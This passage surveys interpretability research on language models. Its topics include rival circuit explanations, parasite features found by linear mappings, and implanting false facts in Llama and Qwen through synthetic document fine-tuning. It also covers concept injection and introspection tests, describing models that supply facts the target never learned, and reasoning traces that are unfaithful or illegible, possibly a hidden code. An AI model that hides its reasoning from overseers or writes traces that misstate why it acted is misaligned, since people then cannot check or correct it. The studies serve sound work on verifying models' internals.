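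In one approach, they started from *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR after everything else has been deleted. They then looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate that fit with the readings of the units feeding into it. In the other, they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where the results of interchange interventions matched the algorithm every time.

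| What they looked for in the XOR network | Number found |
|---|---|
| Circuits that reproduce every output | 85 |
| Logic-gate interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 |
| Minimal mappings that match one of the two algorithms perfectly | 159 |

One unit can support several interpretations. For example, a unit that adds two binary inputs has an activity of 0, 1 or 2. It can be read as an OR gate if the threshold is between 0 and 1, or as an AND gate if the threshold is between 1 and 2. Each choice limits how the later units can be read, but several combinations may still work.

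As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of rival circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These are undercounts, partly because the researchers skipped the larger circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

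Some of these rival explanations differ only in minor ways. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, and some circuits may differ by only one connection. But both of the XOR algorithms they tested fitted the same network perfectly, even though the algorithms have different intermediate steps. A researcher's record of the network's reasoning would therefore depend on which algorithm they happened to test.

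It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Networks that learned several logic gates at once, up to about four, had fewer interpretations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A language model learns far more tasks, but it also has far more units. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

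### Any algorithm in any network

Méloux and colleagues mapped variables onto sets of individual units. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when researchers may first redescribe a layer by any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, for interventions that copy activity from other runs. The proof makes five assumptions:

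- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as strings of text can.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the correct output for every input.

Roughly, the second assumption means that a layer's activations identify the input. A complicated enough mapping can therefore recover the input, calculate the value of the algorithm's variable, and store it in one of the new coordinates. When a researcher swaps this coordinate, the third assumption allows the mapping to convert the result into activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. The mapping therefore performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

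Behavioural tests are still useful, because the theorem covers only algorithms that give the same outputs as the network. An algorithm that classifies a bridge as safe when the network classifies it as unsafe is already ruled out. But if two algorithms always match the network's outputs and compute them differently, unrestricted mappings will support both.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such mappings can be found in practice. They trained a small network on the task with two pairs and compared linear mappings with more flexible ones. With linear mappings, accuracy for the algorithm that computes *B*₁ and *B*₂ fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that those variables are no longer available there. But accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer with flexible mappings, which even scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

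They then studied Pythia, a family of language models, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Flexible mappings reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size they tested. The mappings also worked, though less well, on the two smallest trained models, which had never learned to complete these sentences correctly.

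The mappings did not always succeed. Another algorithm, which copies the first input before doing anything else, stayed near 50% with every mapping on the first task. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the mapping they used. The mapping for the language model also failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples.

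### Parasite features

Linear mappings can also find variables that the network does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the absurd hypothesis that the gender of an English subject determines whether its verb is singular or plural, so that "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". A competent language model does not follow this rule, but an interchange intervention can make it look as if it does.

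In a simplified version, one activation, *d*, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and no later layer uses it. Another, *s*, controls the verb, so that the model writes "is" when *s* is below −1 and "are" when it is above 1. Every subject is singular, so *s* is always −2. A researcher applies a linear mapping to the two activations, with *u* = *d* and *w* = *s* − 2*d*. She copies *u* from the woman's sentence into the man's, leaves *w* alone, and converts back with *s* = *w* + 2*u*.

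| Sentence | *d* | *s* | *u* | *w* | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | is |
| Woman | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4 | is |
| Man, with *u* from the woman's sentence | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | are |

The swap changes the verb to "are", as the hypothesis requires, even though gender never affects the verb when the model runs normally. The mapping has joined two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that controls the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. They prove that an invertible linear mapping can always create one if the two directions exist and the activations are sufficiently well separated. They prove the same for rotations under stricter assumptions.

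Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a feature for gender and verb number in a Pythia model with a billion weights. Their second case is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units column to the tens. An earlier benchmark had proposed that language models have a variable for this carry. Researchers could not find it in Llama 3.1 8B by rotation, even though the model adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. Sutter, Yao and colleagues allowed a slightly more flexible linear mapping and apparently found it. Copying the variable from "18 and 11", which needs no carry, into "27 and 64" was meant to change the answer from 91 to 81, and the intervention had high accuracy.

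Two further checks suggested that Llama does not use this variable. First, the researchers moved the activations around the plane that the mapping had found. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. When they tested the real rule that a singular subject takes a singular verb, the sentences lay in the regions that produced their own verbs. Second, when the researchers removed the whole plane from the activations, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They treat this small drop as strong evidence, not proof, because a model can sometimes compensate for a missing part. They also used the carry information to change answers by amounts other than ten, which no correct method of addition would do.

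The definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally independent, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues define causal independence only informally. One sign of it is that the directions concern unrelated properties. It is easy to tell that gender and verb number are unrelated, but a bridge's recorded defects are related to its weakness, so the engineer would have to rely on checks like those for the carry variable.

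### Allowing only simple mappings

One response is to allow only linear mappings. This is independently justified because later layers can easily use information in linear form. If a mapping needs a large network to find a variable, we have little reason to think the model can find it too. This restriction resembles Lewis's use of natural properties against Putnam.

Whether networks store everything linearly is an empirical question. An experiment that allows only linear mappings cannot answer it, because linearity is built into the experiment. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store sequences non-linearly, though they knew of no non-linear causal variable in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues found that the accuracy of linear mappings rose during training at about the time the Pythia model learned its task, while flexible mappings scored well throughout.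 They were inclined to conclude that the model's representation was linear, but could not formally justify this.

The restriction also fails to rule out some rivals. Multiplying an activation by −1 is a linear operation, so AND and NAND still fit equally well, and parasite features occur with linear mappings too. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, who doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

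Some preference for simplicity seems necessary if a network can make mistakes. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that classifies pairs of objects as same or different, and is correct except for one pair of different objects, which it classifies as the same. An algorithm with a special rule for that pair fits the network exactly. A simple algorithm without the rule fits less well, but the network misrepresents the pair only if we interpret it using the simple algorithm. An interpreter faces the same choice when deciding whether a speaker has a false belief or means something unusual. Geiger and colleagues suggest reasons to favour the simple algorithm that do not depend on wanting a particular answer. For example, the larger system that contains the network may treat its output as an error and correct it.

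### Requiring success on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept that, with unrestricted mappings, a network implements every algorithm that the theorem covers, because they think each mapping tells a researcher how to control the network. But they deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour. People usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in cases they have not yet observed.

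Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If she does this by first judging whether each pair matches, she should also be able to compare the shapes with a pair of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. Similarly, if a mapping finds *B*₂ in a network when the second pair are faces, it should find it in the same place when they are arrows. The flexible mappings for Pythia failed on new names, which therefore counts against them.

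This requirement makes sense whichever reading the engineer prefers, because she wants to know about bridges she has not inspected. But it does not remove every rival. AND and NAND make the same predictions for all inputs, old and new. The parasite features also worked on test examples that the researchers had kept out of training, because gender and verb number are both easy to detect in new sentences. That case needs a different kind of test, such as checking whether the model ever writes "the woman are" without an intervention.

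The choice of new inputs can also favour one reading. If the engineer believes the model judges strength, she might test the mapping only on other road bridges with load-test figures. Someone who thinks the model responds to recorded defects would want to include a strong bridge with a long list of minor faults. Before seeing any results, the two can agree on a set of test files that covers every kind the model will be given in use.

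### Comparing with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The researchers deliberately did not correct for the large number of comparisons, and a standard analysis of the time found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper recommends a similar check for neural networks, by running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights.

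If a researcher makes *B* random copies, and *k* of them score at least as high as the trained network, the *p*-value is (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1). If none of 20 copies scores as high, the *p*-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If all 20 do, it is 1. Pythia's perfect alignment with the algorithm about names would fail this test, because random models also reached 100%.

The paper applies the test to probes. On film reviews, probes trained on each layer of the language model BERT predicted better than chance whether a review was positive, but none did significantly better than probes trained on the same layer in 100 random copies of BERT. On parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. A random network still carries much of the information in its input, and a probe can learn to extract it.

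Comparing the trained network with random networks assumes nothing about which reading is correct, so nobody can accuse the engineer of choosing this test to favour her own. It can show that a method would find an algorithm even in a random network. It is less useful for choosing between two explanations that both fit the trained network much better than they fit random ones. The carry variable would probably pass this test, because a random network cannot add and is unlikely to have a direction that changes sums by ten.

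### Treating equivalent explanations as one

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends that researchers report all explanations that fit equally well, instead of picking one arbitrarily. If they narrow the set by allowing only certain mappings, they should state that restriction as an assumption and not present the result as a discovery. When two explanations are mirror images of each other, researchers can agree in advance to count them as one.

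That is a reasonable way to treat AND and NAND, but it would be a mistake to treat two explanations as one merely because they have agreed so far. Suppose the engineer tests a pattern by swapping it only between weak bridges that all have recorded defects and strong bridges that have none. The interpretations "this bridge is weak" and "this bridge has a recorded defect" will then predict every result equally well.

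The engineer can test whether the pattern represents weakness or recorded defects by copying it from a run on a strong bridge with rusty railings into a run on a bridge with a clean file. The answer should stay "safe" if the pattern represents weakness and change to "not safe" if it represents recorded defects. No swap could separate AND from NAND, because the algebra guarantees that they agree. The engineer therefore needs a proof that no swap can separate two interpretations, or at least a search for swaps that would, before she treats them as equivalent.

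## Checking methods on cases where the answer is known

Researchers can check a method for reading a model's internal activity by putting known content into the model and seeing whether the method recovers it, much as a laboratory checks a scale by weighing a standard mass. If the method recovers the content, they have some reason to trust it where they don't know the answer.

Suppose the engineer wants to know whether her probe would detect the model's belief that Ashford has a cracked bearing. She could train copies of the model on invented reports that another bridge, Denby, has a cracked bearing, then see what the probe shows about Denby. Applying the result to Ashford requires two assumptions. The *planting assumption* is that the training gave the copies a belief about Denby, not just a habit of repeating the reports. The *transfer assumption* is that a method that works on planted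 beliefs also works on beliefs the model picked up in ordinary training.

The laboratory knows the standard mass independently of the scale, but nobody has an independent measure of what a model believes, so researchers have to use other tests of belief to show that they planted one. This makes even a high score hard to interpret. If the engineer trains 100 copies and her probe classifies 90 of them as believing the reports, it seems to detect 90% of beliefs. But the training may have produced a belief in only 60 copies and a well-learned role in the other 40. The probe could then have reached the same score by flagging all 60 believers and 30 of the role-players, which would mean it mistakes 75% of role-players for believers.

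### Implanting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The facts differed in how strongly they conflicted with what the model had already learned:

| Kind of false fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
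| Altered version of an earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV league in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Plain falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The researchers mainly used *synthetic document fine-tuning*. To train Llama on the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they started with a detailed description of a world where this is true. Another language model wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as textbooks and news articles. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried stating the claim in a persuasive system prompt, and directly editing the weights that seemed to store the fact.

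To test *generality*, Slocum and colleagues set tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it. Llama might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. A second language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. Document training and prompting both led Llama to use the false facts in these tasks, though they worked less well for the plain falsehoods. Direct editing mostly failed. Making the documents more varied, without changing their number, hardly affected Llama's answers to direct questions but led it to use the fact much more in related tasks.

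The researchers tested *robustness* by telling Llama that it had just been trained on something false and asking it to answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text containing the implanted claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was obviously false. One trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text about it. That change with context looks more like acceptance, or a fragmented belief, than a single stable belief.

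Slocum and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations by training a truth probe on general knowledge and applying it to the implanted claims. After either document training or prompting, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false, except for the most obviously false claims. But the prompted models often abandoned the same claims under scrutiny, so passing this test does not guarantee that a model will stick to a claim.

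A stricter test used 60 topics. The researchers implanted false facts in Llama 3.1 8B on 20 topics and true facts on another 20, and left the other 20 alone. They trained a probe on 59 topics to separate true statements from false ones and tested it on the one left out. Because some implanted facts were true, the probe could not succeed merely by detecting that a fact was implanted. It still identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those dated after the training data ended and three of the five altered versions of earlier events.

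Neither result settles whether Llama believed the facts. The probe might have missed a difference that more training examples would reveal. Where it did find a difference, disbelief may not have been the cause. Slocum and colleagues found that a probe of this kind responded partly to signs that a text described a hypothetical scenario and to how normal the text was. Their synthetic documents also used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages, and a model can believe a fact that it represents as surprising.

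### Supplying the fact in the prompt

Document training requires a new model for each set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on documents about many false facts, each preceded by its fact in the tags. They then gave the model facts it had never trained on.

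The training was meant to make the model treat the fact as something it knew, rather than play a model that believed it. The *belief rate* is therefore the share of responses that act on the fact without citing the tags or the prompt as its source, even in the reasoning trace. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, acted on about 90% of the facts after similar training, but its belief rate stayed at or below 0.2. It was mostly following the tags, which would have been missed by counting every response that acted on the facts.

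Sutradhar and Roger also tested the models in multi-turn conversations. A user asked about the fact, objected that reliable sources contradicted it, and then claimed to have checked authoritative references and demanded a correction. A conversation counted as a success only if the model asserted the fact at the start and still asserted it after both objections. The tag-trained model succeeded more often than the original model with a prompt, but less often than models trained on documents about a single fact.

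The researchers then added reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for acting on the fact and never naming its source. This made the model more resistant to objections, though less so than the single-fact models, and slightly worsened its answers to questions that presupposed the truth. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the reward may have taught the model only to stop mentioning the tags. The belief rate is also less informative after this training, because the model was rewarded for the behavior that the rate measures.

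For evidence beyond behaviour, the researchers used a *Jacobian lens*, which estimates the words that an activation makes the model more likely to output. They counted how often it produced words such as "false" and "wrong" from the middle layers. The original model would not normally assert the false facts as its own knowledge, so they had it process text that the tag-trained model had written. In the original model, words about falsity appeared far more often than when the prompt contained no fact. In the tag-trained model, these words were as rare as when a model recalled true facts. This counts against the idea that the tag-trained model still registers the false facts as false while repeating them.

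### Belief or thorough pretence

Slocum and colleagues tested pretence directly by telling Llama to pretend that a false fact was true and to answer every question accordingly. Llama did well on ordinary questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its own reasoning. Models trained on documents passed both tests, and the researchers concluded that they were not simply pretending.

The comparison rules out a pretence that the model drops when a user asks for scrutiny, but training can produce more persistent roles. Sturgeon and colleagues' intensively trained characters stood by false claims when challenged far more often than the lightly trained ones did. A model trained on 40,000 documents could also resist objections because its training produced a persistent role.

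A fairer comparison would train the pretence as thoroughly as the fact. The engineer could fine-tune one copy of her model on documents that report Denby's cracked bearing. She could train another copy to answer as an inspector who wrongly insists that the bearing is cracked, and fine-tune it on documents about him, including some that state that the bearing is sound. If both copies argue in debate that the bearing is cracked and budget for its repair, these tests do not distinguish belief from a thoroughly trained role. But if the second copy stops budgeting for the repair whenever it plans maintenance outside the role, that test detects pretence, so it would be informative if the first copy kept budgeting.

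The way a model acquires a claim might also bear on whether it believes it. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known institutions, believable fictional ones, or none, and this made little difference to how well the implanting worked. A careful reader would trust some of these sources more than others, so the training seems to work more through repetition than through the strength of the evidence. The result could still be a belief, because people also come to believe things they hear often. But the finding gives the engineer a reason to test whether the model revises the claim sensibly when given new evidence.

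An interpretationist would say that a model believed a false claim if it used the claim in every context, revised it as a believer would, and showed no internal sign of the truth. Anyone who still calls this pretence has to explain what else belief requires. The model in the gravity example falls well short of these conditions, because it could still identify the inverse cube law as false.

### Injecting a concept

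The planting assumption is easier to defend when the planted content is a pattern of activations. In *concept injection*, researchers add a known vector to a model's activations and ask the model what it notices. They know exactly which numbers they added, although calling those numbers "a thought about dust" is still an interpretation.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether several of Anthropic's Claude models could detect a concept injected into their activations. To get a vector for "dust", he recorded a model's activations on the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

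A trial counted as a success only if the response was coherent, reported an injected thought and identified the concept correctly. The model also had to report the thought before mentioning the word, since a model that has just written "amphitheaters" for no reason could infer from its own text that something is wrong. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one.

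Lindsey tested whether injections simply make a model more likely to answer "yes", and found that they did not increase affirmative answers to unrelated questions. He also tested whether the model claims a detection just to have a reason to mention the concept. When the prompt let it discuss any concept if it detected nothing, the success rate was still 18%. Random vectors had to be much stronger to make Opus 4.1 report an injection, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

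The role reading is relevant here too, because training after pre-training affected the results. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often reported injections that had not occurred. Models that had only been pre-trained also gave many false reports, and none scored above zero once Lindsey subtracted these from the successes. How readily a model reports an unusual thought therefore depends partly on the character it has learned.

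The engineer can use these rates to decide how far to trust a report. A model with a 3% false-report rate would still have about a 5% chance of making no false reports in 100 trials (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so the true rate could be about 3%. Suppose it is, and the model reports 20% of injections. If researchers inject something in half the trials, a report makes an injection about 87% likely (0.2/(0.2 + 0.03)). In ordinary use, where perhaps 1% of conversations contain a comparable disturbance, a report makes a disturbance only about 6% likely (0.002/(0.002 + 0.0297)). The 6% figure assumes that the model detects natural disturbances as well as injected vectors, which Lindsey's experiment does not show.

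### An injected thought or something unusual

Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend on the internal state it describes, but not by way of text the model has already written. The report must also come from an internal representation of that state, not just from an impulse to say the word for it. He considers his evidence that models meet this last condition indirect.

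Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, proposed a simpler explanation. In Lindsey's main experiment, every injection also made the model's activations unusual, so a general ability to detect irregularity would produce the same reports. They added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not alter its activations.

The researchers could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced his pattern when the only possible answers were an injection or nothing, but they also often reported an injection when the prompt had created the obsession. The researchers then added "manipulation by text" as a third answer. Llama performed near chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also reproduced much of Lindsey's pattern but failed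 the three-answer version.

The false reports may mean that the model uses "injected thought" for anything unusual (a shifted-meaning reading), or that it uses the words in their ordinary sense and mistakes an effect of the prompt for an injection. Davidson's interpreter had the same choice when her friend called a ketch a "yawl". Offering a third answer gives the model a way to mark the distinction, and its failure to use that answer suggests that it can't tell an effect of the prompt from an injection. On either interpretation, the report is not good evidence that someone altered the activations.

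Lindsey had used a different test to show that models can distinguish an injected word from text. He injected a concept such as bread while a model processed an unrelated sentence. When he asked about their thoughts, models could often name the concept, and they could still copy out the sentence correctly. This makes it less likely that they mistake the injection for words in the prompt. But the sentence was not designed to create an unusual internal state, so the result does not answer Singh and colleagues' objection.

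Singh and colleagues also argue that accurate detection would not be enough to show that a model represents its own states. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation exceeded a threshold, without representing anything about its own states. Researchers would also need evidence about the mechanism behind the model's reports.

Other replications suggest that detecting an injection and identifying it are separate processes. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald found that two large open models could both detect injections. When the models named the wrong concept, they most often guessed "apple", and their wrong guesses were conceptually unrelated to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald think that a model names the right concept only because the injection makes it more likely to talk about that concept.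 If so, a correct name is not further evidence that the model can inspect its own state.

Results also depend on the form of the answer. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that the token probabilities of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reflected an injection even though its sampled answers denied one by default. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model detected up to 95.5% of injections and identified 71.2% of new concepts, with no false positives. The paper presents this as support for the view that models have more introspective ability than they normally show. Singh and colleagues are more cautious because fine-tuning may add a mechanism for this one task instead of revealing a general ability.

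### When the input is enough

Researchers can also calculate an answer from a model's activations and ask the model to predict it. In one such experiment, which Singh and colleagues re-examined, the prompt contained a false claim that contradicted a fact the model knew, such as that Rome is the capital of France. The original researchers used activations to measure how strongly the model represented Paris and Rome. They divided each measure into three levels and showed the model labelled examples. The model's success at predicting the levels seemed to show that it could examine its own beliefs.

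Singh and colleagues trained a simple probe on only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome". These vectors are the same in every context, so the probe had no information about the conflict. For Gemma 3 27B, the probe predicted the level for the true answer with 57% accuracy, compared with 48% for the model itself. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 50% and 46%. The models could therefore have succeeded without access to their own activations, by learning which names tend to go with which level, perhaps because some names are more common.

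### Descriptions written by another model

In *activation verbalisation*, researchers insert activations from a *target model* into a second language model, the *describing model*, and ask it questions about them. The describing model answers in ordinary English, so the engineer could ask it directly what the target model represents about Ashford. Some methods train the describing model to answer such questions, while others use it as it is.

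*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the describing model needs the target model's activations to do well on an existing test. The test requires it to recover facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the target model's input. As a baseline, the same kind of model received the input text and the question, but no activations.

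| Method | Accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy with Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained describing model | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Trained describing model | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

A high score on this test is therefore no evidence that a description reveals anything beyond the input. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the target model's activations. Llama could answer many of the questions from the reconstruction alone, about as well as the trained describing model did. A describing model could similarly recover the name of the country from the activations and supply the currency from its own knowledge.

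To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with imaginary countries, foods and sports, and trained only the target model on their biographies. Both describing methods scored zero on every question. The researchers then used a larger set of invented people, with at most ten possible answers to each question, and varied which model was trained on the biographies.

| Target model knows the people | Describing model knows the people | Accuracy of the trained describing model |
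|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.15 to 0.33 |
| No | Yes | 0.12 to 0.45 |

The last row is the most worrying because the describing model supplied facts that the target model had never learned, which a faithful description could not include. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since there were few possible answers, but presenting guesses as descriptions of another model's activations does not make the describing model any more reliable.

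Before trusting a description that the target thinks Ashford is unsafe, the engineer could use a describing model that has learned that Ashford is unsafe and train only the target on reports that Ashford is sound. A faithful description should then change, and one that stays the same probably comes from the describing model. Li and colleagues suggest a similar test, using questions that the two models answer differently. Their experiments used two methods and models with about 8 billion weights, so newer or larger describing models might do better.

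### Reading words without a describing model

The Jacobian lens avoids this problem because it doesn't use a second language model. It turns activations into words with a linear map and the target model's own output layer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to find representations that a model is ready to put into words. They call these representations the *J-space*.

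The researchers tested these representations by intervening on them. According to Anthropic's summary, patterns in the J-space cause the model's performance in certain reasoning tasks, even though they are smaller than its other representations. Once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls "its higher-order cognitive functions". At least in such tasks, then, a word that the lens reads from the J-space affects the model's performance and is not just a by-product of processing.

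The interventions also show a limit of the falsity count. Anthropic reports that Claude does not need the J-space to recall simple facts, so a model could store the correct baking temperature elsewhere even if the lens shows no word for "false" while the model gives the wrong temperature. The lens also does not separate the belief reading from the role reading, because a model playing a nervous inspector is ready to put the inspector's opinions into words.

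### From planted contents to natural ones

A planted fact can be easier to detect than a natural belief because planting it can have side effects. An early version of Slocum and colleagues' training led the model to mention the implanted subject in unrelated conversations. When the researchers asked what false information it had recently learned, the model sometimes named the implanted fact. But it did so about as often when they asked for true information, so it was responding to how prominent the subject was, not to whether the claim was true. Asking about "surprising beliefs" also often exposed the fact, because the training documents had described it as surprising. A method could therefore pass a test on these models but fail on an ordinary belief that lacks these side effects.

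Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from fictional ones such as Hogwarts. A probe that separates these models from the original might be detecting this confusion rather than the planted fact. The engineer can check by planting a true fact with the same kind of documents, or by planting the false one in a different way, such as with synthetic conversations, which Slocum and colleagues found could work about as well as documents. If a probe succeeds with only one kind of training material, she has little reason to expect it to work on beliefs from ordinary training.

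The engineer can also look for known answers that nobody planted. Li and colleagues suggest using the dates when models' training data end. Suppose a bridge closed in March, and she has one version of a model with data up to January and another with data up to June. She gives both the same question about the bridge, and uses a describing model whose own data end before March. If its descriptions mention the closure only for the later version, the method has recovered something the model learned in ordinary training. That would support the transfer assumption for knowledge of events, but a character the model plays could draw on the same knowledge.

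## Explaining a model's actions from its written reasoning and from altered prompts

Before sending a lorry on a detour, the model writes that Ashford has two cracked bearings, that cracked bearings can fail, and that the lorry should avoid the bridge. This reasoning trace is *valid* if its steps lead from the file to the decision, and *faithful* if the reasons in it are the ones that led the model to the decision. A trace can be valid without being faithful. For example, the model might avoid every bridge with a long file, but write a valid argument about bearings each time.

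### Correct answers with invalid traces

A computer cannot easily check whether an argument in English is valid. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, therefore used iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems with a record of the quantities each answer depends on. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine), the number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in a manatee, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The problem asks for the total number of organs in the marsh's manatees, with every number replaced by its remainder after division by 23. The marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 glands and 18 ilea, or 39 organs. Dividing 39 by 23 leaves 16, and 21 × 16 is 336, which leaves a remainder of 14, so the answer is 14.

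A trace could also reach 16 by adding the 18 ilea to the 21 manatees instead of to the 21 glands. The sum and the final answer would be correct, but the step would make no sense. The checking program would reject it because the program compares the quantities used in each step with those the problem requires.

The researchers trained a small language model from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, using only valid traces. They then tested it on longer problems.

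| Operations | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, just over half of these invalid traces had no mistake in form or arithmetic, so a reader could find the error only by comparing the trace with the problem.

Puduppully and colleagues then damaged the training traces. In one version, they shuffled all the tokens in the first 10% of each trace's sentences. A model trained on these traces learned to write a scrambled opening followed by normal steps, so none of its traces was valid. It still answered 98.5% of the 15-operation problems and 60.1% of the 23-operation problems correctly, about as many as the original model. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, accuracy at 15 operations was 75%, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without a trace. The scrambled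 text probably helped by keeping names and numbers available for later steps, although it no longer stated anything about the problem.

Another model was trained on traces from unrelated problems. On problems of the same lengths as those in training, it answered 82% correctly, compared with 88% for the model trained without traces, so there is no sign that the unrelated traces helped.

Earlier researchers had noticed that models trained on iGSM rarely compute a quantity they don't need, and took this as evidence of planning. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the training traces had no unnecessary steps either. When they trained a model on traces that computed everything in the problem, only 40% of its traces for 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, down from 99.9%. They also changed a problem's question but kept the rest of its text, so that some steps towards the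 original answer were no longer needed. With 20 operations, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and most of the extra steps were ones the original question had required. This is evidence of a learned habit, but over 96% of these solutions still had no unnecessary steps, so the model mostly adapted to the new question.

Puduppully and colleagues conclude only that a correct answer with a plausible trace is not enough evidence that the trace means what it appears to mean, especially on problems harder than those in training. They did not measure whether traces are faithful, and an invalid trace does not show that the model did no useful reasoning internally. Their models are also too small and artificial to support direct conclusions about commercial ones.

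### Traces that people cannot read

Larger models sometimes write reasoning traces that nobody can follow. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 reasoning models and found that most of them, though not Claude, wrote partly illegible traces before returning to clear prose for the final answer. The traces were less legible on harder questions.

It is unclear what the illegible passages do. When Jose made models answer using only the legible parts of their traces, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts were useful. But when a model attempted the same question many times, its more legible attempts were no more or less accurate than the others. Jose considers several explanations, including a hidden code, a side effect of training, and leftover tokens that no longer have a function. If the passages are a hidden code, a shifted-meaning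 reading of the trace would be correct and researchers could try to work out the code, whereas leftover tokens would have no meaning to translate.

### Whether a trace explains an answer

Barez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a readable trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy explanation of a model's answer. A network performs many computations in parallel, while a trace lists steps one at a time, so the trace may omit or misdescribe what determined the answer. They also cite experiments in which a hint or the order of the options changed a model's answer without being mentioned in the trace.

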